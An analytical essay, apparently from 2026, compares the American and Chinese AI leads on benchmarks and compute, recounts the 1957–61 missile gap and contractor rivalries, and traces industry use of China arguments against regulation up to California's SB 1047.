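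By the same reasoning, OpenAI was about three weeks behind on December 3, because the first released model to match GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index was Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9. The United States trails China in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi.

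### How often first place changed hands

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Intelligence Index. In April, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？*, 2026). Anthropic held first place alone by early June. It then beat its own record three times, with Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1.

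| When (2026) | First on the Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- |
| January | OpenAI |
| April | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, tied |
| June | Anthropic |
| September 9 | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied |
| October 27 | Anthropic |
| October 28 | Google |
| November 9 | Anthropic |

The lead changed at least six times in eleven months, and Google held it for twelve days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task.

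The lead changed less often on the Epoch index. OpenAI held it from January until June 9, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 moved ahead by less than a point, and Anthropic was still first in August. No Chinese model came first on either index, and Epoch AI has found that every frontier model since 2023 was American.

Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, states that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) quotes the survey's finding that the two countries' models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and puts Anthropic's lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent.

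Stanford's comparison uses ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Top models there had ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Most people's questions aren't hard enough to separate the best models, so the votes can be close even when one model is much better at difficult coding or research tasks. Stanford's number may be the more useful one for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is a much weaker guide to which country is closer to automating AI research.

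### What the rankings leave out

Companies don't release all their models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private ones, and the rankings can't show how much earlier. Even some ranked models weren't available to everyone. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, when only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). Claude Fable 5 topped the index in June, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it was "not currently available for use".

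Developers can also tune models to well-known tests, on purpose or by training on text that contains the questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version of the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A few days later, Artificial Analysis switched to a version in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the score. Kimi's deficit grew from 3 points to 12, and all the American models it had beaten passed it.

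That may be a sign of tuning, but the new version also dropped some tests and added harder ones, which would spread out the scores even without tuning. Kimi still came first on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0. *How far behind are open models?* offers better evidence because it compares 17 benchmarks and separates the private ones from the public ones. Open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on public ones.

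The order of the American companies also depends on the tests used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, instead of Claude Fable 5.2, across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

The models also differ in price. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, while Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44 and scores four points lower. How much a user spends can affect the score more than which company made the model. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on its cheapest setting and 58 on its most expensive, a difference of 23 points, compared with 19 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi.

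Chinese models only partly deserve their reputation for being far cheaper than American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Moonshot charges the same price per token (a word or piece of a word) for Kimi K3.1 Pro as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored nine points higher on the October index.

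None of these scores measures adoption. If China's goal is to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, as Chan testified, a three-month lag may hardly matter to it. A company that can download a good-enough model and run it itself has little reason to care who is first. The lag matters much more if the goal is to find software vulnerabilities before anybody else, or to use AI to build better AI.

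### A lead in compute is not the same as a lead in models

The American lead looks much larger in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent of the total, up from 40 percent in 2019. These shares are rough because the data end in March 2025 and cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers.

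Epoch AI's estimates for individual training runs show how compute differs between companies. These models all came out between July and November 2025, and the scores are from an earlier edition of the Epoch index:

| Model | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Epoch score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI, now SpaceX) | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 66 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 15 | 145.3 |
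| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 4.2 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.6 | 138.5 |

Epoch describes the first three compute figures as speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for Grok 4 to have used less compute than GPT-5 or Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower. It used over a hundred times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only about two points less.

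A large lead in compute can produce only a small lead in models, because followers benefit from published techniques, distillation and open-weight models, and because matching a known level of capability takes fewer resources than reaching it first. Compute is also used to run experiments and serve customers, which capability scores don't measure. A country with five times the compute could therefore be only months ahead today and still have more room to speed up later. This is why some people who want a slower pace rely more on the compute lead than on the model lead.

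### Which rival companies respond to

The measurements suggest that OpenAI has more reason to worry about Anthropic and Google than about Moonshot. Companies' safety policies show what each company has allowed itself to do in response to a rival, but the policies rarely identify the rival.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if "another frontier AI developer" released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition, if followed, limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but a second company with the same rule could lower its own in response, and so on.

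Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policies contained a similar exception in case a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. The February 2026 revision went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. It also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic would still delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Safety then depends on the size of the lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a three-week lead leaves little time for a delay.

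Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 makes the adoption of its protections partly dependent on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month also depends on what others do, but less explicitly. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, meaning one that people couldn't already bring about with existing tools. A Meta model that would have been unacceptable can therefore become acceptable after a competitor's release.

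These clauses treat domestic and foreign competitors alike, so a careless release by SpaceX would count the same as one by DeepSeek. A law that bound every American developer would stop American releases from triggering the clauses, but Chinese releases could still trigger them.

Reports of hurried launches are more specific, and most of them involve American rivals. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. The newspaper attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

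Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and took the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI had planned to release it later that month, according to The Verge.

A Chinese company has prompted a similar reaction at least once. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman praised it publicly and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek changed the date.

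This evidence mainly concerns one company, and much of it comes from anonymous employees. Release dates alone can't make up for these limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and Google's was its fourth model in seven weeks, but when companies release models this often, some releases will fall close together by chance.

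## The missile gap and American weapons contractors, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, many American officials, politicians and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. At one point, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the middle of 1961. The Soviets had four ICBM launchers by then, and the United States had about forty ICBMs in service.

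The missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union also had races inside it. In the United States, the Air Force, Army and Navy competed for money and missions, and aircraft and car companies competed to build their missiles. Several of these competitors would gain if the Soviet threat looked large.

### How the forecast reached 500

The number 500 first appeared in a forecast of Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers, and Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. In 1956, the American intelligence agencies predicted in a joint forecast, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

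Economists at the CIA then noticed in photographs that the planes' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been. Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, alongside a CIA history of the missile gap.

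The agencies were still arguing about bombers when the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote an aide who recalled that President Eisenhower had already been worrying about a Soviet satellite for at least three years, mainly because of what it would reveal about Soviet missiles.

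The public was far more alarmed. In December, the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Kaplan argues that Air Force Intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number. Its analysts had worked out how many weapons the Soviets would need to destroy a list of American targets, then assumed they would build that many.

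In November 1957 a panel gave Eisenhower a similar warning. Its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, also chaired the board of RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. The panel feared that Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its report was secret, but the Washington Post published the main conclusions in December.

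Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears. He announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In the American press, the columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the idea of a gap.

The forecasts for mid-1961 fell as that date approached. The figures below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the February 1960 estimate (*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department later published) and Bird and Bird. Every figure except the first covers only missiles on launchers.

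| Date of the forecast | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 1957 | up to 500 | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | between the services' figures (CIA) | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | higher | no separate figure |
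| Later count | 4 | | |

Even the low end of the February 1960 forecast was 35 times too high. The Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 640 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963, when they had 91. It predicted 880 by mid-1964, but a later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 205 to 235.

### How satellites settled the question

Some analysts doubted the missile gap before they had satellite photographs. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but found only 25. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that deploying 500 missiles could take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale.

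This evidence wasn't enough, because the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Air Force generals concluded that the missiles could be somewhere else. Some intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran American nuclear bombers and ICBMs, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. To disprove such claims, the CIA had to photograph nearly every place where a missile could be.

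U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended after May 1, 1960, when the Soviets shot one down on its way to suspected missile sites. Corona, a secret photographic satellite programme, succeeded that August on its fourteenth attempt, returning more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. As coverage improved over the following year, many suspected missile sites turned out to be something else or in the early stages of construction.

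In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, supported this conclusion by telling his contacts that the missile gap was a hoax. By September, all the agencies except the Air Force agreed that the Soviets had very few ICBMs and would not have many more for some months.

The Soviets could probably have built more ICBMs, but their first model was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate launch sites, and used a propellant that crews could not leave in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The Americans had estimated Soviet capacity roughly correctly but misjudged how much of it the Soviets had chosen to use.

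### Six missiles from three services

American companies were meanwhile working on at least six long-range or intermediate-range missiles:

| Missile | Service | Type | Main contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas | Air Force | ICBM | Convair (part of General Dynamics) |
| Titan | Air Force | ICBM, ordered as a backup to Atlas | Martin |
| Minuteman | Air Force | ICBM with solid fuel | Boeing |
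| Thor | Air Force | Intermediate range | Douglas Aircraft |
| Jupiter | Army | Intermediate range | Chrysler |
| Polaris | Navy | Submarine-launched, with solid fuel | Lockheed |

The Air Force's ballistic missile programmes alone involved more than 30 major contractors and cost about $2 billion a year. Together they were the largest military programme the United States had ever undertaken, according to GAO's *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), an audit for Congress.

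The Thor and Jupiter missiles were nearly identical. Each weighed about 110,000 pounds, had a range of 1,500 miles and used a 150,000-pound-thrust engine from Rocketdyne, which had business whichever missile won. The armed services couldn't agree on who should build such missiles, so in November 1955 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson let the Air Force develop Thor for use on land while the Army and Navy developed Jupiter for ships. The Navy left in 1956 to build Polaris. Wilson then ruled that only the Air Force could operate land-based missiles with a range above 200 miles, so the Army was building a missile it would never use. *Jupiter (SM-78/PGM-19A)*, a chapter from a history of American missiles, recounts that the Army persuaded the Defense Department to continue Jupiter as insurance against Thor's failure.

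The Air Force called its original schedule for the Thor missile a "maximum risk" plan. It scheduled the first flight for July 1957, two months after engineers were due to fire a complete missile held down on a test stand. Three companies competing for the contract then promised first flights between September 1956 and March 1957. One of them wanted more firings on the ground, and the evaluators criticised its approach as "conservative". The evaluators also thought all three companies were probably too optimistic, but the Air Force still made the first flight seven months earlier.

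The test stands were late, partly because the Air Force and the contractor spent months arguing over who should pay for $252,530 of equipment. So the Air Force started flight tests more than a year before ground tests of a complete missile began. The Army tested every Jupiter on the ground before flying it and had better results in flight. After faulty fuel pumps caused crashes, the Army stopped flying Jupiters from February to May 1958 and had no more failures from that cause. The Air Force kept flying and lost one Thor and one Atlas that, according to GAO, it could have saved without disrupting its test programme.

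The comparison has limits. GAO said it could not directly attribute the Thor failures to the missing test stands, and the Air Force had withheld records from the auditors. Thor also entered service first, in Britain in 1958, while Jupiter reached Italy only in 1960. But the Thor contest is a good example of companies promising to move faster than their customer had originally asked, and of the customer then accepting more risk.

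By August 1957, Wilson wanted to end the rivalry. Time reported that he had ordered the head of each programme and his own missile adviser to combine Thor and Jupiter into one missile, probably by October. Supporters of the two services quarrelled in public. *The Great Missile Hoax*, an article in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that competition was useful between truly different approaches, but that one of two similar projects should be dropped. Newspapers reported the association's charge that the Army's claims of success were full of "half-truths" (Papers Past's *U.S. Missile Programme*).

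Wilson's committee missed its September deadline and still hadn't chosen between the two missiles when Sputnik went up. Six days later, Eisenhower ordered both into full production. He had approved merging the two programmes before Sputnik, so the Soviet launch probably saved one of them, though the committee might have remained deadlocked anyway. Although the government controlled both budgets, it couldn't end a race between its own armed services once the race with the Soviet Union seemed urgent.

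The unwanted Jupiter missile also affected the race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Air Force put Jupiters in Turkey, near the Soviet border, in 1962. The United States removed them the next year, partly because of the Cuban missile crisis, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile*.

### Who promoted the gap, and what they gained

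The Air Force gained most clearly from the missile gap. More Soviet missiles meant more targets to hit and more American losses to allow for, both reasons to buy more bombers and missiles. The Air Force was also the main source of intelligence on Soviet bombers and missiles, so it helped measure the threat that justified its own budget.

But the Army's and Navy's low estimates also suited their own interests. A smaller Soviet threat would weaken the Air Force's case for several thousand ICBMs and leave more money for other forces. Many people at the CIA and the Air Force dismissed the low numbers as self-serving, and also because the head of Navy intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Yet the two services were much closer to the truth, so knowing who would gain from an estimate was a poor way to judge whether it was correct.

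The clearest link to a contractor involves Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force who wanted to run for president in 1960. Thomas Lanphier, a former assistant to Symington who was now assistant to the president of Convair, told him that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. In August 1958, Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles asked an interagency committee to check Lanphier's claim. The committee found no evidence for it, but Symington still complained to Eisenhower.

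These meetings show that an employee of the maker of Atlas had access to the head of the CIA, but not that he influenced the estimates. Kaplan points out that Convair would benefit from a larger Soviet programme, but Lanphier may also have believed what his friends in the Air Force had told him. His complaint also contained a good argument against the gap. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready, and the CIA had counted only six Soviet test flights. If that count was right, the forecast of 500 had to be wrong, and over the following months Dulles and his staff reached the same conclusion.

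Some people promoted the idea of a missile gap because they had seen only one side of the evidence. After 1958, the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including RAND, whose analysts then relied on Air Force numbers. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 missiles, but they didn't know that other agencies expected 50. In a widely read 1959 article, RAND's Albert Wohlstetter relied on the same high forecasts to argue that a surprise attack could destroy America's ability to retaliate.

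John F. Kennedy promised during the 1960 campaign to close the missile gap. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed him on the differing estimates that July. The briefing couldn't have proved Kennedy wrong, because the agencies' main forecast for mid-1961 was still well over 100 Soviet missiles. Kennedy had an electoral reason to repeat the claim that there was a gap, and an official document that supported it. He won the popular vote so narrowly that almost any issue could have been decisive, so the result is little evidence of how much the missile gap helped him.

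Contractors also advertised heavily. Eisenhower complained to reporters in January 1961 that nearly every magazine carried pictures of Titan or Atlas missiles, whatever the advertisement was selling. He feared that Americans would come to think the country was working only on weapons. His complaint is not evidence that the advertisements changed a procurement decision or an intelligence estimate.

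### What historians disagree about

Historians and political scientists have offered at least four explanations for the missile gap and the weapons that followed. Howard Stoertz, who wrote the CIA's internal review in 1968, mainly blamed honest error under secrecy. Analysts had good evidence of Soviet tests but almost none of production or deployment. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a 1961 draft that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to refuse. The CIA review concluded that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it.

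This explains the first forecast well, since CIA and Air Force analysts both accepted it. It does less to explain why the Air Force kept its numbers high after its colleagues had lowered theirs. British intelligence also made better estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme from much the same evidence, so assumptions must have mattered as well as secrecy. (The British did relatively poorly on shorter-range missiles.)

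Kaplan rightly emphasises rivalry between the services. Officials added 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate, and their positions closely followed the interests of their services. Electoral politics also gave the highest numbers a larger audience. When the Eisenhower administration lowered its forecast early in 1960, Senate Democrats suspected that it had changed how it measured the threat in order to hide the danger. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had said that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build, which was a better method but looked convenient in an election year.

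James Kurth gave contractors a larger role in *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973). He argued that when a large production line is about to finish one weapon, the government tends to give it a contract for a similar one, a pattern he called the follow-on imperative. Lockheed, for example, built Polaris and then Poseidon. The government may want to keep skilled teams together, while members of Congress want to protect local jobs. The theory can hold even if nobody exaggerates a foreign threat. It explains which company gets the next contract better than it explains why intelligence analysts expected 500 Soviet missiles.

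In a 2000 study, Eugene Gholz tested the supposed power of contractors by examining Curtiss-Wright, which was second only to General Motors in the value of its American military contracts during the Second World War. Despite its size and political connections, the company lost its place during the Cold War as a leading maker of aircraft and then of engines, because the services preferred its competitors' products. This is strong evidence against the idea that the government rescues every big contractor. It is weaker evidence about the influence of the whole industry, since the money that Curtiss-Wright lost largely went to other contractors.

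Secrecy and shared assumptions best explain why the missile gap forecast was wrong at first, and service rivalry best explains why the Air Force defended it for so long. The evidence that contractors created the belief in a gap is weak, though many of them profited from it.

### What Eisenhower resisted and what Kennedy built

Eisenhower was sceptical of the missile gap partly because he remembered earlier forecasts of a bomber gap. When the missile gap became a political issue in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecasts had relied on a second bomber factory that didn't exist. Eisenhower also approved the CIA's satellite programme in February 1958, and he rejected the Gaither panel's most expensive proposals, including a national system of fallout shelters.

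Secrecy made it hard for Eisenhower to defend his position, because he could not tell Symington about the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. He also stopped U-2 flights for sixteen months during the controversy, which left the CIA with less of the evidence that might have ended it. His resistance was only partial, since after Sputnik his administration started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

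On January 17, 1961, three days before he left office, Eisenhower warned in his farewell address against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex", his term for the combination of a large permanent military and a large arms industry. He also said that the country needed both. The words "sought or unsought" cover influence that nobody planned, such as a town's dependence on a missile factory. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that historians and defence analysts still disagree about how powerful the complex was, or whether it existed as a distinct force at all.

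Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1961 that he had seen no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman missiles, though he also cut two planned Titan squadrons. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 Titans and 656 missiles on submarines.

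The correction may still have had some effect, because the Air Force had wanted several thousand ICBMs. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) explains the final number largely as a compromise between McNamara, the Air Force and Congress. Both countries built missiles throughout the 1960s, and by about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States, which they hadn't in 1961.

### How well the comparison with AI works

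In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used the missile gap as a warning about AI. They argued that American experts had rushed to build ICBMs because of a Soviet lead that didn't exist, and that talk of an "AI gap" with China could lead to the same mistake. They didn't dismiss China as a threat, and they recommended better intelligence about what rivals are doing. (They also repeat Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs. The September estimate gave 10 to 25, and the count of four came later.)

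*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns that describing AI development as a race can itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, whether or not the foreign lead is real. The decision to produce both Thor and Jupiter supports part of this argument, since fear of the Soviets led the government to give up a limit it had already chosen.

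The comparison is weaker when it comes to the rivals' actual capabilities. The Soviet missile programme was real, but for several years it produced almost no usable ICBMs. Chinese developers release capable models that anyone can test, and the best of them are only months behind the American frontier. Belfield and Ruhl were writing before ChatGPT, when the American lead in AI was harder to measure. In 1960, people argued about whether the United States was behind, whereas today almost everybody agrees that it leads China in AI and the argument is mostly about how quickly it could lose that lead.

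Evidence is also much easier to get now. Counting Soviet missiles took a new kind of satellite, but a government laboratory can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it within days. CAISI, which sells no models and has no weapons budget to defend, can play the role the CIA's economists played in the argument about bombers. But unreleased models, military uses and the number of chips in Chinese data centres are still hard to observe, and another false gap could most easily develop in those areas.

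The largest difference between missile contractors and AI companies is who pays them. Convair could sell Atlas missiles only to the American government, or to others with its permission, so the company's income depended on whether officials believed in the threat. AI companies have millions of private customers, who will keep buying their models whatever officials think of China. CNAS (2021) described AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Altman's appeal for public money in 2017 resembled a contractor's use of the Soviet threat, but AI companies now cite China more often to avoid regulation than to win government contracts.

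Private funding also limits what a government can do about the race at home. Eisenhower could have stopped Thor or Jupiter by refusing to pay for it. If a government refused to buy an AI model, the developer would lose some sales but could continue with private money. To slow the developer down, the government would need a law, control over the developer's chips or the developer's voluntary agreement.

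## California's SB 1047 and the rise of the China argument

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some opponents had warned that the bill would help China. Technology companies had used that argument against regulation since at least 2018. But Newsom didn't mention China when he explained the veto, and his reasons were closest to those of opponents who hadn't mentioned it either.

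### From breaking up Facebook to regulating AI

The early history comes mainly from Transformer and the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), both critical of the industry. Both quote Mark Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate in April 2018 about falling behind Chinese competitors. The hearing transcript is less one-sided, since Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but said they would fall behind without enough freedom to innovate.

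Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which an Associated Press journalist photographed, were blunter. They included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone asked about breaking up Facebook. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar point in 2019 when she said that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies.

In 2021, members of Congress proposed four bills to limit the power of the largest technology companies. A lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook called the bills a threat to national security, partly because their limits on mergers would not apply to foreign rivals. Twelve former defence officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. None of the four bills became law, but the China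 argument may not be the reason, since the companies also had many other arguments and plenty of money for lobbying. President Biden had already rejected the China argument in July 2021, in an executive order that called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. China was also tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent by then, which made Sandberg's comparison less convincing.

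The China argument gained official support from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior executives of Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell cloud computing to the government. The commission warned in its final report, in March 2021, that the United States was not ready to compete with China. According to Transformer, the commission wanted five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

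The members' companies stood to gain from some of this, but the commission also called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness, which was unhelpful to Google and Amazon. It mainly asked for public money and export controls, not for an unregulated industry. Schmidt went further in an interview quoted in Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, saying that regulation would slow everybody down and that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". That described China poorly, since its campaign against its own technology companies in 2021 wiped about $1 trillion off their market value. After the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its director founded a privately funded successor, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI.

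The leading AI developers were still asking Congress for rules in 2023. In May, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. In July, Dario Amodei asked senators to secure the chip supply to protect the American lead, and to require tests of powerful models. Companies testifying that year cited China more often to argue for military spending. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had military contracts, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to use new technology in war would win.

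Investors were quicker to cite China as an argument against regulation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast that officials who wanted to punish technology companies talked very differently once he mentioned China, and would then tell him that American companies had to succeed (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). A year later, his firm led the campaign against SB 1047.

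### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion) and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to protect these models from theft, test whether they could cause "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or something similarly grave. Developers would also have had to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any copies under their control.

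Wiener weakened the bill considerably in August. He dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges. *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a post by supporters, explained two other changes. A developer who modified somebody else's model would have duties only if the modification cost at least $10 million, and the state's attorney general could seek civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

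The thresholds matter for the China argument because they would have exempted most Chinese models, even those on sale in California. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, the 2025 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all far below the limit. But GPT-5 would have escaped too, and of the five models in that comparison, only Grok 4 was clearly above it. (A state agency could have changed the definition from 2027.)

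The bill would probably not have delayed the largest developers by much, because they had already promised to run similar tests. Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a law based on such policies would burden it less than it would a competitor without one.

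### What each side said about China

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most direct use of the China argument. The firm, which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on August 2 that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this made it "the worst time" for new burdens. According to Transformer, the firm also paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

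Chinese developers were only months behind, so the important question was how long the bill would delay American ones. The firm also feared that developers would leave for other states or countries, including China. Four professors who supported the bill gave reasons to doubt this in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the bill was less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China, and that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.

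OpenAI cited competition with China to argue for federal rather than state rules on AI. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". The company supported Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

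OpenAI's argument is only partly convincing. Fifty different state laws could cost companies more than one federal law. But if a safety test slows an American developer relative to a Chinese one, it does so whether California or Congress requires it. OpenAI also didn't estimate how long SB 1047 would delay any developer.

Members of Congress made their clearest China argument late and briefly. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, first wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped, that liability would stop companies releasing open-weight models, and that some companies might leave California. She worried about American competitiveness but didn't mention China. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated most of these objections to the speaker of the State Assembly,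 and added near the end that the American lead over China was "by no means guaranteed". Lofgren had already opposed the bill for much the same reasons before she used the China argument.

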